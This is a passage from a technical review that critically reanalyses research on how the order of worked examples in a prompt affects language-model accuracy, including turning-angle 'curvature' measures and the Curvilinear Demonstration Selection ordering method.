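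A random shuffle of 1,169 examples will almost never produce such an order, because there are about eight examples per label and shuffling scatters them through the prompt. Comparing random shuffles therefore compares only well-mixed orders, and a small spread between them doesn't rule out a large effect from an unusual order. The same caution applies to reasoning tasks.

### Does the spread grow with worked examples?

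Chung and colleagues put one set of examples into five random orders and measured the standard deviation of the five scores. It stayed low on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks it grew as they added examples, both for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-14B and for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. They call this strong and growing "path dependence", and it is one of their main reasons for thinking that the model learns from the prompt.

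They report the same trends in their repeat runs. The table gives the standard deviations from those runs, in percentage points. The longest prompts have 128 examples in number theory and 90 in geometry.

| Model and task | Who wrote the rationales | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Dataset | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | Itself | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
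| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Dataset | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Itself | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | Stronger model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Dataset | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | Itself | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Dataset | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Itself | 0.72 | 1.13 | 1.62 | 1.16 |
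| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | Stronger model | 2.05 | 2.06 | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The spread rises steadily for Qwen2.5-14B with dataset rationales, as the claim predicts, but it doesn't rise for Qwen3-14B with the same kind of rationales. Five of the ten rows end higher than they began and five end lower. The geometric mean of the ten ratios of last figure to first is 1.01.

Five scores are also too few to measure a spread well. The relative error of a standard deviation from $n$ scores is roughly $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 35% when $n$ is five. To pass the usual 5% significance test, one such standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other. Only two rows change by that much between the shortest and longest prompts, both with examples by a stronger model. Qwen3-8B's spread more than triples, and Llama's shrinks to a quarter.

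The claim looks better supported if we consider only dataset rationales. With these, the spread rises in three of the four rows, and by about half on average, but that increase is still only about one and a half standard errors from no change.

#### Spread that has nothing to do with order

A model's score can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Chung and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, under which Qwen3 picks each token partly at random. Suppose Qwen3-14B always gives the same answer to nine tenths of the 540 number theory questions and has an even chance of getting each of the other 54 right. Its score would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{54 \times \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 3.7$ questions, or 0.68 percentage points, even with the examples in the same order. The spreads in the first row of the table are about that size.

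If the two sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sampling}}$$

An observed spread of 0.80 points with 0.68 from sampling would leave 0.42 for order. Separating the two effects would require running a single order several times. Chung and colleagues report no such runs, so their spreads are better read as upper limits on the typical effect of order.

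Llama 3.1 8B with dataset rationales is the only row where order clearly matters. At an accuracy of about 25% on 479 questions, random sampling could produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and Llama's is well above that at every prompt size. But its spread is no larger with 90 examples than with 32. In the other nine rows, no spread is clearly larger than sampling could produce if every question were equally uncertain. That extreme case is unrealistic, so order probably contributes something in those rows too.

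### Order compared with the choice of examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's accuracy depends more on which examples a prompt contains or on their order. They tested 15 models, from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemma 3 with 27 billion, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set into ten random orders, and measured accuracy with each of the 100 resulting prompts on the same 500 test questions. Prompts for GSM8K and MATH had eight examples, and classification prompts had two per label.

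To give different sets "the same" order, the researchers sorted each set into a default order, alphabetical for mathematics, and then rearranged the positions in the same way. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, their two measures are

$$\text{order} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} \operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{choice} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j} \operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

One comparison keeps the set of examples fixed and varies their order, while the other keeps the order fixed and varies the set. Averaged across all results, the effect was 1.97 points for order and 2.25 points for the choice of examples.

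| Dataset | Order | Choice | Choice divided by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| New York Times topics | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| New York Times locations | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| GSM8K | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

Order made the least difference on the two mathematics sets, both in points and relative to the effect of which examples were chosen. With short prompts, then, mathematics is not especially sensitive to order. This is consistent with the claim by Chung and colleagues, which is about how the effect of order changes between 16 and 128 examples.

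The measured effect of the choice of examples also includes some effect of order. The third problem in one alphabetical list is unrelated to the third in another, so changing the set also changes the sequence arbitrarily. If no ordering of positions is better than another in general, we can subtract the variances to estimate the effect of the choice of examples alone. This gives $\sqrt{2.20^2 - 1.39^2} \approx 1.7$ points on GSM8K and about 1.1 for the overall averages.

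That makes order look even more important, but the figure for order includes arbitrary changes in a model's answers. In Cheng and colleagues' test, adding eight examples switched 183 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,319 GSM8K answers between right and wrong. If reordering examples switched answers at the same rate, and no order were really better than another, scores on 500 questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Li and colleagues measured 1.07 points for this model on GSM8K.

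#### Can anyone find a good order in advance?

A better test is whether an order that does well on one set of questions also does well on new ones. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders on 1,000 development questions and ran the best one on the 500 test questions. On mathematics and other tasks with free-form answers, the chosen orders reached over 95% of the accuracy of the best order on the test itself, but an average order already came close to the best. Across the 11 models tested on GSM8K, an average order scored 42.6%, the chosen one 44.3%, and the best one on the test questions 46.4%, so choosing an order recovered a little under half of the possible gain.

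The gain of 1.7 points shows that some orders are better for a given model and set of examples. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces gained the most, at 4 points each on GSM8K and 5 to 6 on MATH, while the ordinary models gained less than 3. This may mean order matters more for models that reason at length, as Chung and colleagues would expect. However, the 7-billion-parameter model of the two averaged only 12.4% on MATH here. In *From Harm to Help*, it scored 42% without examples on AIME 2025, which is much harder. Something other than mathematical ability must have lowered its MATH score, such as answers that ran too long or that the scoring script couldn't parse. A better order may have helped with that problem.

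Good orders did not carry over between datasets. When Li and colleagues reused the best order from MATH on GSM8K, nine models averaged 40.0%, the same as with random orders. When they reused the best order from GSM8K on MATH, the models averaged 14.5%, against 14.8% with random orders. We should expect this, because the two datasets' prompts contain different problems. Only a list of positions can carry over, such as "put the alphabetically fifth problem first". The result isn't evidence against ordering problems by content, such as putting easy ones first.

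In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) selected examples that performed well across many random orders. The resulting prompts were robust to changes in the order and number of examples, but they performed worse than prompts with randomly chosen examples. Schoch and Ji also found that advice about how many examples to use doesn't always hold for other sets and orders, which is a reason for caution about any curve of accuracy against number of examples measured with a single order.

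### Easy examples first

Teachers usually start with easy problems, and machine-learning researchers have long tried ordering training data the same way, which they call curriculum learning. If worked examples act as training data, easy-to-hard is an obvious order to try.

Ma, Jiang and Huang (2025), in *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning*, did so with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured difficulty by the number of operations a question needs. Finding the head coach of the Los Angeles Lakers takes two: "select" the team and "project" to its coach. Counting the states that border Colorado takes three: "select", "project" and "aggregate". A fine-tuned model worked out these operations for every question. They put an example in a prompt only if its operations matched the opening operations of the new question, so the Lakers question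 could serve as an easier example for the Colorado one.

Ma and colleagues usually had more qualifying examples than would fit in the prompt, so they tried four ways of choosing among them. They then compared an easy-to-hard order with a random one, averaging accuracy over five benchmarks.

| How they picked the examples | Random order | Easy to hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one per difficulty level | 70.11 | 72.37 | +2.26 |
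| At random | 71.17 | 71.70 | +0.53 |
| Easiest first | 70.55 | 70.79 | +0.24 |
| Hardest first | 70.29 | 69.77 | −0.52 |

Order helped most when the examples differed most in difficulty, which makes sense because sorting examples of equal difficulty changes nothing. But the largest average gain, 2.26 points across five benchmarks, depends heavily on two small ones. It falls to about 1.4 points when the benchmarks are weighted by their number of questions. StrategyQA, one of the two small benchmarks, has 229 yes-or-no questions and gained the most, at 5.7 points or 13 questions. Its prompts contained 1.8 examples on average, so some had at most one, and sorting could not have changed those prompts.

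The easy-to-hard order also puts the most relevant example last. Every example matches the opening operations of the new question, so the example with the most operations matches the most of it. In the GSM8K prompt that Ma and colleagues print, the four examples need 5, 6, 7 and 8 operations, and the new question needs 8. A model that gives more weight to the last example would do better with this order even if it learned nothing from the progression. Ma and colleagues didn't test a hard-to-easy order. A useful comparison would keep the same example last and shuffle the others, although that would require prompts with more than two or three examples.

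#### A curriculum of parts

In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of progression, where the early examples teach parts of a later task. They trained small transformers from scratch to compute the remainder when $b^{a^x}$ is divided by 59. The model isn't given $a$ and $b$ and has to infer them from examples that pair a value of $x$ with its answer.

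With 7 in place of 59, if $a = 3$, $b = 5$ and $x = 2$, then $3^2 = 9$, and $5^9$ leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. In the curriculum version, each sequence began with examples of $a^x$, went on to examples of $b^x$, and ended with the full task. In the ordinary version, every example showed the full task. To keep the comparison fair, the models trained on the ordinary version also trained on the two parts, but in separate sequences.

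Both groups became accurate on new combinations of $a$ and $b$, but the curriculum models made fewer errors. The curriculum models could also answer the first question of the full task before seeing any example of it, while the other models could only guess.

Lee and colleagues looked for the reason with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict a value from a network's activations. In the curriculum models, probes could recover both $b$ and the exponent needed for the full task, and they worked best in the fifth and sixth of the eight layers, before the answer was ready. In the other models they mostly failed. The early examples don't show this exponent. They show the remainder of $a^x$ after division by 7, which is 2 in the small example, but the full task needs the remainder after division by 6, which is 3. Using 2 would give the wrong answer, because $5^2$ leaves a remainder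 of 4 after division by 7, while $5^3$ leaves the correct remainder of 6. So the models have to work out $a$ and use it in a new calculation, because chaining the answers they have seen isn't enough.

In another test, the early examples used one pair of numbers and the full task used a different pair. Models trained with 4 or 8 examples of the full task per sequence failed completely and didn't recover as they saw more examples. Those trained with 16 improved slightly, so they had apparently also learned to infer the full task directly. Lee and colleagues call their probe evidence correlational, since a value can be readable from the activations without the model using it. The failure with mismatched numbers, however, supports their account.

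This is good evidence that a transformer can combine lessons from earlier examples in its prompt. It is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the two groups saw different examples, and Lee and colleagues didn't compare the curriculum with the same examples shuffled or reversed. Their models also trained on 200 million sequences built in exactly this way. They point out that ordinary text often introduces parts before wholes, as textbooks do, so a language model might learn to do something similar. They leave tests on language models to future work.

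#### Easy to hard in actual training

If reading examples resembles training on them, we should be able to use evidence about training to predict which order will work. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three base models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and shuffled orders. They tried several measures of difficulty. The table uses the number of reasoning steps, the closest to Ma and colleagues' measure.

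| Model | Test | Shuffled | Easy to hard | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | GSM8K | 53.52 | 54.30 | 56.05 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 60.35 | 59.77 | 65.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 62.50 | 60.35 | 70.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MATH | 21.68 | 25.78 | 19.53 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 18.75 | 16.41 | 17.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.55 | 21.88 | 20.31 |

Ordering the examples from hard to easy was better for all three models on GSM8K, but easy-to-hard was better for two of the three on MATH. Across all five benchmarks, hard-to-easy was better in nine of the fifteen comparisons with this measure of difficulty. Jia and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model, the task and how difficulty is measured.

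One possible reason is that models are influenced most by what they trained on last. A hard-to-easy order ends with problems like those in GSM8K, and an easy-to-hard order with problems more like those in MATH. This would explain five of the six rows, all except Mistral on MATH.

The smaller differences may be noise. Each benchmark had 512 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Llama's gap of 10.5 points on GSM8K, or 54 questions, is too large to attribute to the choice of test questions, but the researchers report no repeated training runs, and another run might have given a different gap. The results may also contain a copying error, because two different measures of difficulty have exactly the same five scores for Mistral in one direction.

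Even in training, where everyone agrees that a model is learning, ordering examples from easy to hard is not reliably best. Prompts might work differently, but the comparison with training gives no strong reason to expect easy-to-hard order to be best there.

### From order to learning

Order sensitivity alone can't show whether a model is learning from its examples, though Chung and colleagues take it as a sign of learning. A model could learn without being sensitive to order if it took a single gradient step on all the examples at once. It could also be sensitive to order without learning, if it only looked up answers and favoured recent examples.

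Some sensitivity to order also comes from reading left to right. In causal models, the usual kind, each example can draw only on the ones before it, while in prefix models all the examples can draw on one another. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) reports that causal models are more sensitive to order than prefix models. If so, part of the effect comes from the design of the network and would be there whatever the model does with its examples.

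Treating order sensitivity as a sign of learning also leads to strange conclusions. GPT-2 would be learning when an unlucky order makes it label every film review "positive", and a much better model reading 1,000 bank messages would not. Among the models that Chung and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B is the most clearly sensitive to order, and its average score on the dataset's geometry examples never rises above 33%. Qwen3-14B gains almost five points in number theory as the prompt grows from 16 to 128 examples, and its scores hardly vary with order. In these results, a large spread looks more like a sign that a model is having trouble with its prompt.

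We could learn more from the effects of order if we knew whether later examples build on earlier ones. Suppose one worked example explains an invented operation and another uses it without explanation. A model that learns as it reads should get more from the unexplained example when the explanation comes first, while a model that only looks back at the examples when it reaches the new question could find both in either order.

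The attention test that Bertsch and colleagues used for classification could check this on ordinary geometry problems. One could block all attention between the examples, still let the new question attend to them, and compare a good order with a bad one. The good order's advantage should disappear if it comes from each solution preparing the model for the next, but mostly remain if it comes from putting the most useful solutions last.

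## Measuring and building a gradual progression

Chung and colleagues' second principle, that each worked example should lead gradually to the next, predicts which orders of examples should work. Testing that prediction requires a measure of how smooth an order is and a way to find orders that score well on it.

### Turning angles

Chung and colleagues convert each worked example into an embedding. For their test of similarity they had embedded only the questions, but here they include the rationale and the answer, so that the method counts too. They then reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions. A prompt now traces a path through space, from the first example's point to the last. If the points in prompt order are $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the turning angle at example $i$ is the angle between the step that arrives there and the step that leaves:

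$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1}) \cdot (e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\|e_i - e_{i-1}\|\,\|e_{i+1} - e_i\|}\right)$$

The angle is 0 degrees if the path goes straight on and 180 if it doubles back. The total curvature of an order is the sum of these angles:

$$\Theta = \sum_{i=2}^{n-1} \theta_i$$

Suppose four examples lie at A (0, 0), B (1, 0), C (2, 0) and D (3, 1). In the order ABCD, the first two steps are both (1, 0), so the path doesn't turn at B. The last step is (1, 1), so the path turns 45 degrees at C, and the total is 45 degrees. In the order ACBD, the path goes two units right, one unit back, and then on to D. It turns 180 degrees at C and about 153 at B, for a total of about 333.

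The curvature measure does not depend on the length of the steps. Points at 0, 1 and 100 on a line have no curvature, although the second step is 99 times as long as the first. Chung and colleagues describe high curvature as sharp "conceptual jumps", but "jump" more naturally describes a long step than a sharp turn.

Curvature also stays the same when the order of the examples is reversed. Every step then points the other way, and the two minus signs cancel in the dot product, so DCBA turns 45 degrees just as ABCD does. Chung and colleagues write that the examples should guide the model from basic to advanced reasoning steps, but a low curvature is no evidence for or against an easy-to-hard order.

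### Why random orders turn about 120 degrees

One might expect a random path to turn 90 degrees on average, since two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. But successive steps aren't independent, because they share a point. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be three successive points, drawn independently from a cloud centred on zero, with an average squared length of $s$. The dot product of the two steps is

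$$(Y - X)\cdot(Z - Y) = Y \cdot Z - Y \cdot Y - X \cdot Z + X \cdot Y$$

The three products of different points average zero, which leaves $-s$. Each step has an average squared length of $2s$. The cosine is therefore about $-s/(2s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives an angle of about 120 degrees.

*Angles between high-dimensional vectors*, a blog post on this puzzle, gives a geometric reason as well. In many dimensions, the distances between random points are nearly equal, so any three points form a nearly equilateral triangle. Its inner angles are about 60 degrees, so a path along two of its sides turns by about 120 degrees (180 minus 60) at the corner.

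For a fixed set of examples in random order, the average turn is exactly 120 degrees in any number of dimensions. Three consecutive examples form a triangle, whose angles add up to 180 degrees. A random order is equally likely to put each corner in the middle, so the inner angle there averages 60 degrees, and the turn, which is 180 degrees minus the inner angle, averages 120. For example, across the 24 possible orders of A, B, C and D, the two turns add up to 240 degrees on average.

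Individual turns get closer to this average as the number of dimensions grows. In *Sampled Angles in High-Dimensional Spaces*, Connor and Dearle (2020) drew random points and measured the inner angles. The average was always close to 60 degrees, while the standard deviation fell from 16.5 degrees in 10 dimensions to 11.25 in 20 and 9.11 in 30. We can estimate how much random orders differ by using the figure for 20 dimensions and treating the turns as roughly independent.

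| | 16 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 14 | 126 |
| Average turn, with standard deviation | 120° ± 3° | 120° ± 1° |
| Total curvature, with standard deviation | 1,680° ± 42° | 15,120° ± 126° |

These estimates conflict with Chung and colleagues' explanation of why, in their results, accuracy varies more between orders as the prompt grows. They suggest that a longer random order is more likely to contain sharp turns. It is more likely to contain at least one, but with 128 examples every random order contains many, and the orders become more alike in their average turn. If accuracy depended on that average, it should vary less between orders as the prompt grows.

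Total turning varies about three times as much between orders at 128 examples as at 16. But the longer prompt also has about 13,400 more degrees of turning, which is more than 100 times the typical difference between two orders. Random orders of 128 number theory examples changed Qwen3-14B's score by about 0.8 points. If accuracy depended on total turning, the extra turning would lower the score by about 80 points at the same rate, but the score rose. As the standard deviations in the repeat runs showed, it also isn't clear that the spread in scores grows with prompt length.

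The geometry of the embeddings also limits how smooth any order can be. If the examples were all about equally far apart, every order would turn about 120 degrees at every step, so none would be smooth. Real examples cluster by topic, so some orders are smoother than others. Reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions increases these differences, but some of the smoothness may then come from the reduction itself.

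An order can score as fairly smooth while jumping between unrelated problems. Connor and Dearle found that the inner angle is close to 90 degrees when the third point is a near neighbour of the second, which makes the turn about 90 degrees too. If a prompt consists of pairs of almost identical problems, with the pairs in random order, each example has a short step on one side and a long step on the other, so the path turns about 90 degrees each time. That is well below the random average, although every second step goes to an unrelated problem.

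### A correlation from a few orders

Chung and colleagues report that curvature and accuracy are negatively correlated on three subjects from MATH. The correlation is −0.545 in geometry, −0.468 in number theory and −0.628 in counting and probability. Their overall figure of −0.547 equals the plain average of the three.

They don't state how many orders went into each correlation. According to their appendix, they used the random orders of 128 examples from their order-sensitivity test, which had five orders per task. With five points, a correlation of −0.545 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.96 to +0.65. Averaging three such correlations narrows this to about −0.89 to +0.18, which still includes zero. If they pooled results from the test's two models, each correlation would use ten scores but only five different curvatures.

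These five orders also cover very little of the possible range. By the estimate above, their average turns would differ by about one degree. Even if single turns varied by as much as 45 degrees, the averages over 126 turns would differ by only about four degrees. Much of the difference in accuracy may come from randomness in Qwen3's sampling. A correlation among these orders is therefore weak evidence of how well an order that turned 60 degrees per step would work.

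There's also a puzzle about the sign. The appendix correlates accuracy with a smoothness score instead of with curvature:

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + \bar\theta}$$

Here $\bar\theta$ is the average turn in radians (120 degrees is about 2.09 radians), and the calculation adds the scores from two dimensionality reduction methods, PCA and UMAP. Since $m$ rises as the path gets straighter, a benefit from smoothness should give a positive correlation, but the printed correlations are negative. Chung and colleagues probably reversed the sign to report the result in terms of curvature, but if they didn't, the smoother orders did worse.

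### Curvilinear Demonstration Selection

The correlation led Chung and colleagues to look for smooth orders deliberately, using a method called Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS). Despite its name, CDS reorders a fixed set of examples rather than selecting them. It doesn't use the new question, and its embeddings come from a separate model, so it uses no information about the target model either. An order that is gradual for one model is therefore supposed to be gradual for all of them, which is slightly at odds with the first principle, that examples should suit the particular model.

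Trying every order is infeasible because 128 examples have 128! orders, a 216-digit number. The task resembles the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have already studied a version that minimises turning instead of distance, because robots use energy to change direction. *Geometric and LP-based heuristics for the quadratic travelling salesman problem* (Staněk, Greistorfer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that this version is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

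They also describe good tours on a flat map as sweeping around in large arcs, rather like a snail's shell. A spiral through a collection of geometry problems would have low curvature, but few teachers would consider it a progression.

A path can also be straight and still keep changing the subject. Suppose there are three topics with two examples each, at (0, 0) and (0, 1), at (10, 0) and (10, 1), and at (20, 0) and (20, 1). Going along the bottom row and back along the top turns 180 degrees in all and changes topic four times. Finishing each topic before starting the next changes topic only twice, but turns 360 degrees. Chung and colleagues recognise that minimising angles alone can produce large jumps, so they add a distance term to the cost of moving from one example to another:

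$$D_{\text{CDS}} = D_{\text{Euclidean}} + D_{\text{curvature}}$$

The sum gives both terms equal weight, so the balance between them depends on the scale of the distances. In the version that Staněk and colleagues study, the two terms have separate weights. With $d$ for distance and $\alpha_{ijk}$ for the turn at $j$ on the way from $i$ to $k$, the cost is

$$c_{ijk} = \lambda_1\,\alpha_{ijk} + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\,(d_{ij} + d_{jk})$$

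They note that how well their methods do depends heavily on these weights.

This cost depends on three successive points, whereas $D_{\text{CDS}}$ is defined for two examples. The turn at the start of a link depends on where the path came from. A path that goes from B to D turns 27 degrees at B if it came from A and 153 degrees if it came from C, so no single number for the link B–D can be right in both cases. The angle term in $D_{\text{CDS}}$ therefore has to approximate the turn, using a substitute such as a midpoint for the third point. A low total $D_{\text{CDS}}$ makes low total curvature likely but doesn't guarantee it.

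Given a cost for every pair, the method builds an order in a few standard steps.

1. It starts at one example and keeps moving to the cheapest one it hasn't visited. This is the nearest-neighbour heuristic.
2. It improves the tour by 2-opt. This removes two links, reverses the stretch between them, and keeps the change if the total cost falls. Reversing the middle of ACBD, for instance, gives ABCD and shortens the path from 5.2 to 3.4.
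3. It cuts the closed tour to get a list with a beginning and an end. A tour of $n$ examples has $n$ places to cut, and removing the most expensive link leaves the cheapest path.

The whole procedure takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. It may not find the best order, but Chung and colleagues say their claim only requires one that is smooth enough. An order and its reverse score the same, so the procedure can't determine which end of the list should stand next to the new question.

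### How much the new orders gained

Chung and colleagues tested CDS on Qwen3-14B and gpt-5.2, using dataset rationales. They ran it once with embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-4B and once with embeddings from bge-m3. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the original order of the same examples.

| Task | Target model | Embeddings | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
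|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | Qwen3 | +5.22 | +3.34 | +5.42 | +0.21 |
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | bge-m3 | +4.38 | +3.55 | +1.46 | −0.67 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3 | −0.63 | +2.51 | +3.75 | +0.83 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | bge-m3 | +0.42 | +2.09 | +5.22 | +1.25 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | Qwen3 | −0.37 | +1.48 | +3.48 | +0.37 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | bge-m3 | −1.48 | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.18 |
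| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3 | −1.11 | −0.11 | +1.48 | −0.19 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | bge-m3 | −1.30 | −0.18 | +0.92 | +0.37 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | Qwen3 | 0.00 | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | bge-m3 | +0.65 | +3.24 | +2.59 | +2.60 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3 | +0.65 | +1.29 | +2.60 | +2.59 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | bge-m3 | −0.65 | +3.26 | +4.54 | +3.90 |

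CDS did better than the original order in 36 of the 48 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average. The 5.42-point gain in the abstract is the largest of the 48. It comes from geometry with 64 examples, where gpt-5.2 got 387 of 479 questions right with the CDS order and 361 with the original, a gain of 26 questions. With the bge-m3 embeddings the gain was 7 questions, and with 128 examples and the Qwen3 embeddings it was one.

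The 26-question gain in geometry is probably not all luck. If reordering switched about 14% of answers, as adding examples did in Cheng and colleagues' test, chance would typically move the score by about 8 questions. A gain of 26 would then be more than three standard errors, which is unlikely even for the best of 48 results, though the best of 48 will usually overstate the true effect. On DetectiveQA, chance would move the score by 4 or 5 questions, and the largest gain is 7. The DetectiveQA results are more convincing as a group because nearly all of them go in the same direction, but they aren't independent, since all the scores come from the same 154 questions and the two models presumably read the same orders.

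Averaged over tasks, models and embeddings, the gain over the original order was 0.5 points with 16 examples, 1.8 with 32, 2.7 with 64 and 1.1 with 128. If order matters more as a prompt grows, the gain should have been largest with 128 examples. It may have peaked at 64 because the original order happened to be a poor one at that length. In four of the six combinations of task and model, the original order had its lowest score with 64 examples, so almost any other order would have looked good by comparison.

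gpt-5.2 did not benefit from a longer curriculum in geometry either. With the Qwen3 embeddings, its score fell from 81.2% after 16 smoothly ordered examples to 76.0% after 128.

A better test would compare CDS with the average result of many random orders instead of that of one original order. The repeat runs allow a rough version of this comparison for Qwen3-14B in number theory, although they used a different sample of examples.

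| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five random orders | 86.33 | 88.07 | 88.85 | 91.19 |
| CDS, Qwen3 embeddings | 85.56 | 87.85 | 87.78 | 90.74 |
| CDS, bge-m3 embeddings | 85.37 | 87.78 | 87.22 | 91.30 |

The smooth orders did no better than random ones. Chung and colleagues attribute the small gains in number theory to scores that were already high, which left little room to improve. But the same model reached 94.4% with examples it had written itself, so some improvement was possible.

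### A deliberately jagged order

CDS puts related examples near each other, and that might help whether or not the path is straight. To separate the two, Chung and colleagues built a second order from the same examples, using the bge-m3 embeddings. It keeps the distance term but inverts the angle term:

$$D_{\text{jagged}} = D_{\text{Euclidean}} + \left(\max(D_{\text{curvature}}) - D_{\text{curvature}}\right)$$

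This objective still favours short steps, but it now also favours sharp turns. The smooth order beat the jagged one in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. The gap ranged from 0.2 points (Qwen3-14B, geometry, 16 examples) to 7.7 points (gpt-5.2, same task and prompt size). If both models were given the same orders, there are only eight distinct pairs of orders, but eight wins out of eight would still be hard to attribute to chance. This result is better evidence for the second principle than the correlation or the headline gain.

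The original order helps to show where the gap comes from. The table gives averages over the four prompt sizes, in percentage points.

| Task | Target model | Smooth order minus original | Original minus jagged order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | −0.3 | +2.7 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | +3.4 |

In geometry, most of the gap comes from the smooth order doing better than the original, while in number theory all of it comes from the jagged order doing worse. So the original order was good enough for number theory, and the practical advice there would be to avoid bad orders.

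This pattern doesn't quite fit a simple relation between curvature and accuracy. If the original orders turned about 120 degrees per step, as random ones do, we would expect a smooth order to help and a jagged one to hurt on both tasks. Chung and colleagues say that the gain depends on the curvature of the original order. The results would fit if the original geometry orders happened to be jagged and the original number theory orders smooth. Comparing the average turn of all three orders for each task would show whether they were.

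#### Does turning cause the difference?

Chung and colleagues conclude from the jagged order that smoothness is "a causal factor rather than a by-product of grouping similar examples". This is partly right, because they changed only the order and kept the rest of the prompt the same, so the difference in accuracy comes from the order, apart from chance. It's less certain which property of the order was responsible.

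Inverting the angle term doesn't hold distances fixed, because the search can accept longer steps in return for sharper turns. For the four points from earlier, using their true turning angles in radians, the jagged objective is 8.9 for ABCD and 5.7 for ACBD. The search minimizes this value, so it would choose ACBD, even though that path is about 50% longer. The jagged prompts may therefore have placed less similar examples side by side, which the control was meant to rule out. Reporting the length of both paths would show whether they did.

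The two orders probably also end with different examples, so a smooth order could perform better because models often give extra weight to the last few. With only one smooth and one jagged order per prompt, such chance differences don't average out.

### Straight paths inside a model

Research on the internal states of language models suggests one possible reason why sharp turns cause problems for a language model. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the hypothesis that a straight path is easier to predict, because the next point lies roughly in the direction of the last step. They measured the same turning angle in Google's Gemma 2 27B, but along the path that the model's activations take from one token to the next.

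Ordinary text produced straighter paths in the model's middle layers than the same text with its words shuffled. In another test, the model read the words along a random walk through a hidden grid, where each square had its own word. As the walk grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the model became better at predicting which words could come next, and its path over new stretches of the walk became straighter. Across the five lengths tested, straightness correlated at 0.87 with how clearly the model's predictions favored possible next words over impossible ones.

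The relation did not hold for prompts made of separate questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals. With eight examples, the path became straighter only where the text repeated a fixed template, and changes in straightness didn't match the model's success at the task. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, and that only some of these straighten the path.

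A prompt of worked examples lies between the two cases, because it consists of separate questions and answers but each rationale is continuous text. The two measures also differ, since one follows a model's own activations from token to token and the other follows whole examples through another model's embeddings. So these findings neither confirm nor refute the second principle. They do suggest a better test, which is to record the target model's own activations at the end of each worked example and measure how sharply the path through them turns. By that measure, the same order could be smooth for one model and jagged for another, as we would expect from the first principle.

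### What a stronger test would need

A convincing test would present the same examples in many orders, with average turns ranging from perhaps 60 to 160 degrees. The orders would need similar path lengths and the same last few examples, and each would need several runs to measure random variation in the model's answers separately. If accuracy fell steadily as the average turn rose, it would be hard to attribute the drop to anything but the turning. Including a sample of random orders would also show whether the smoothest orders beat an ordinary shuffle or only a deliberately bad order.

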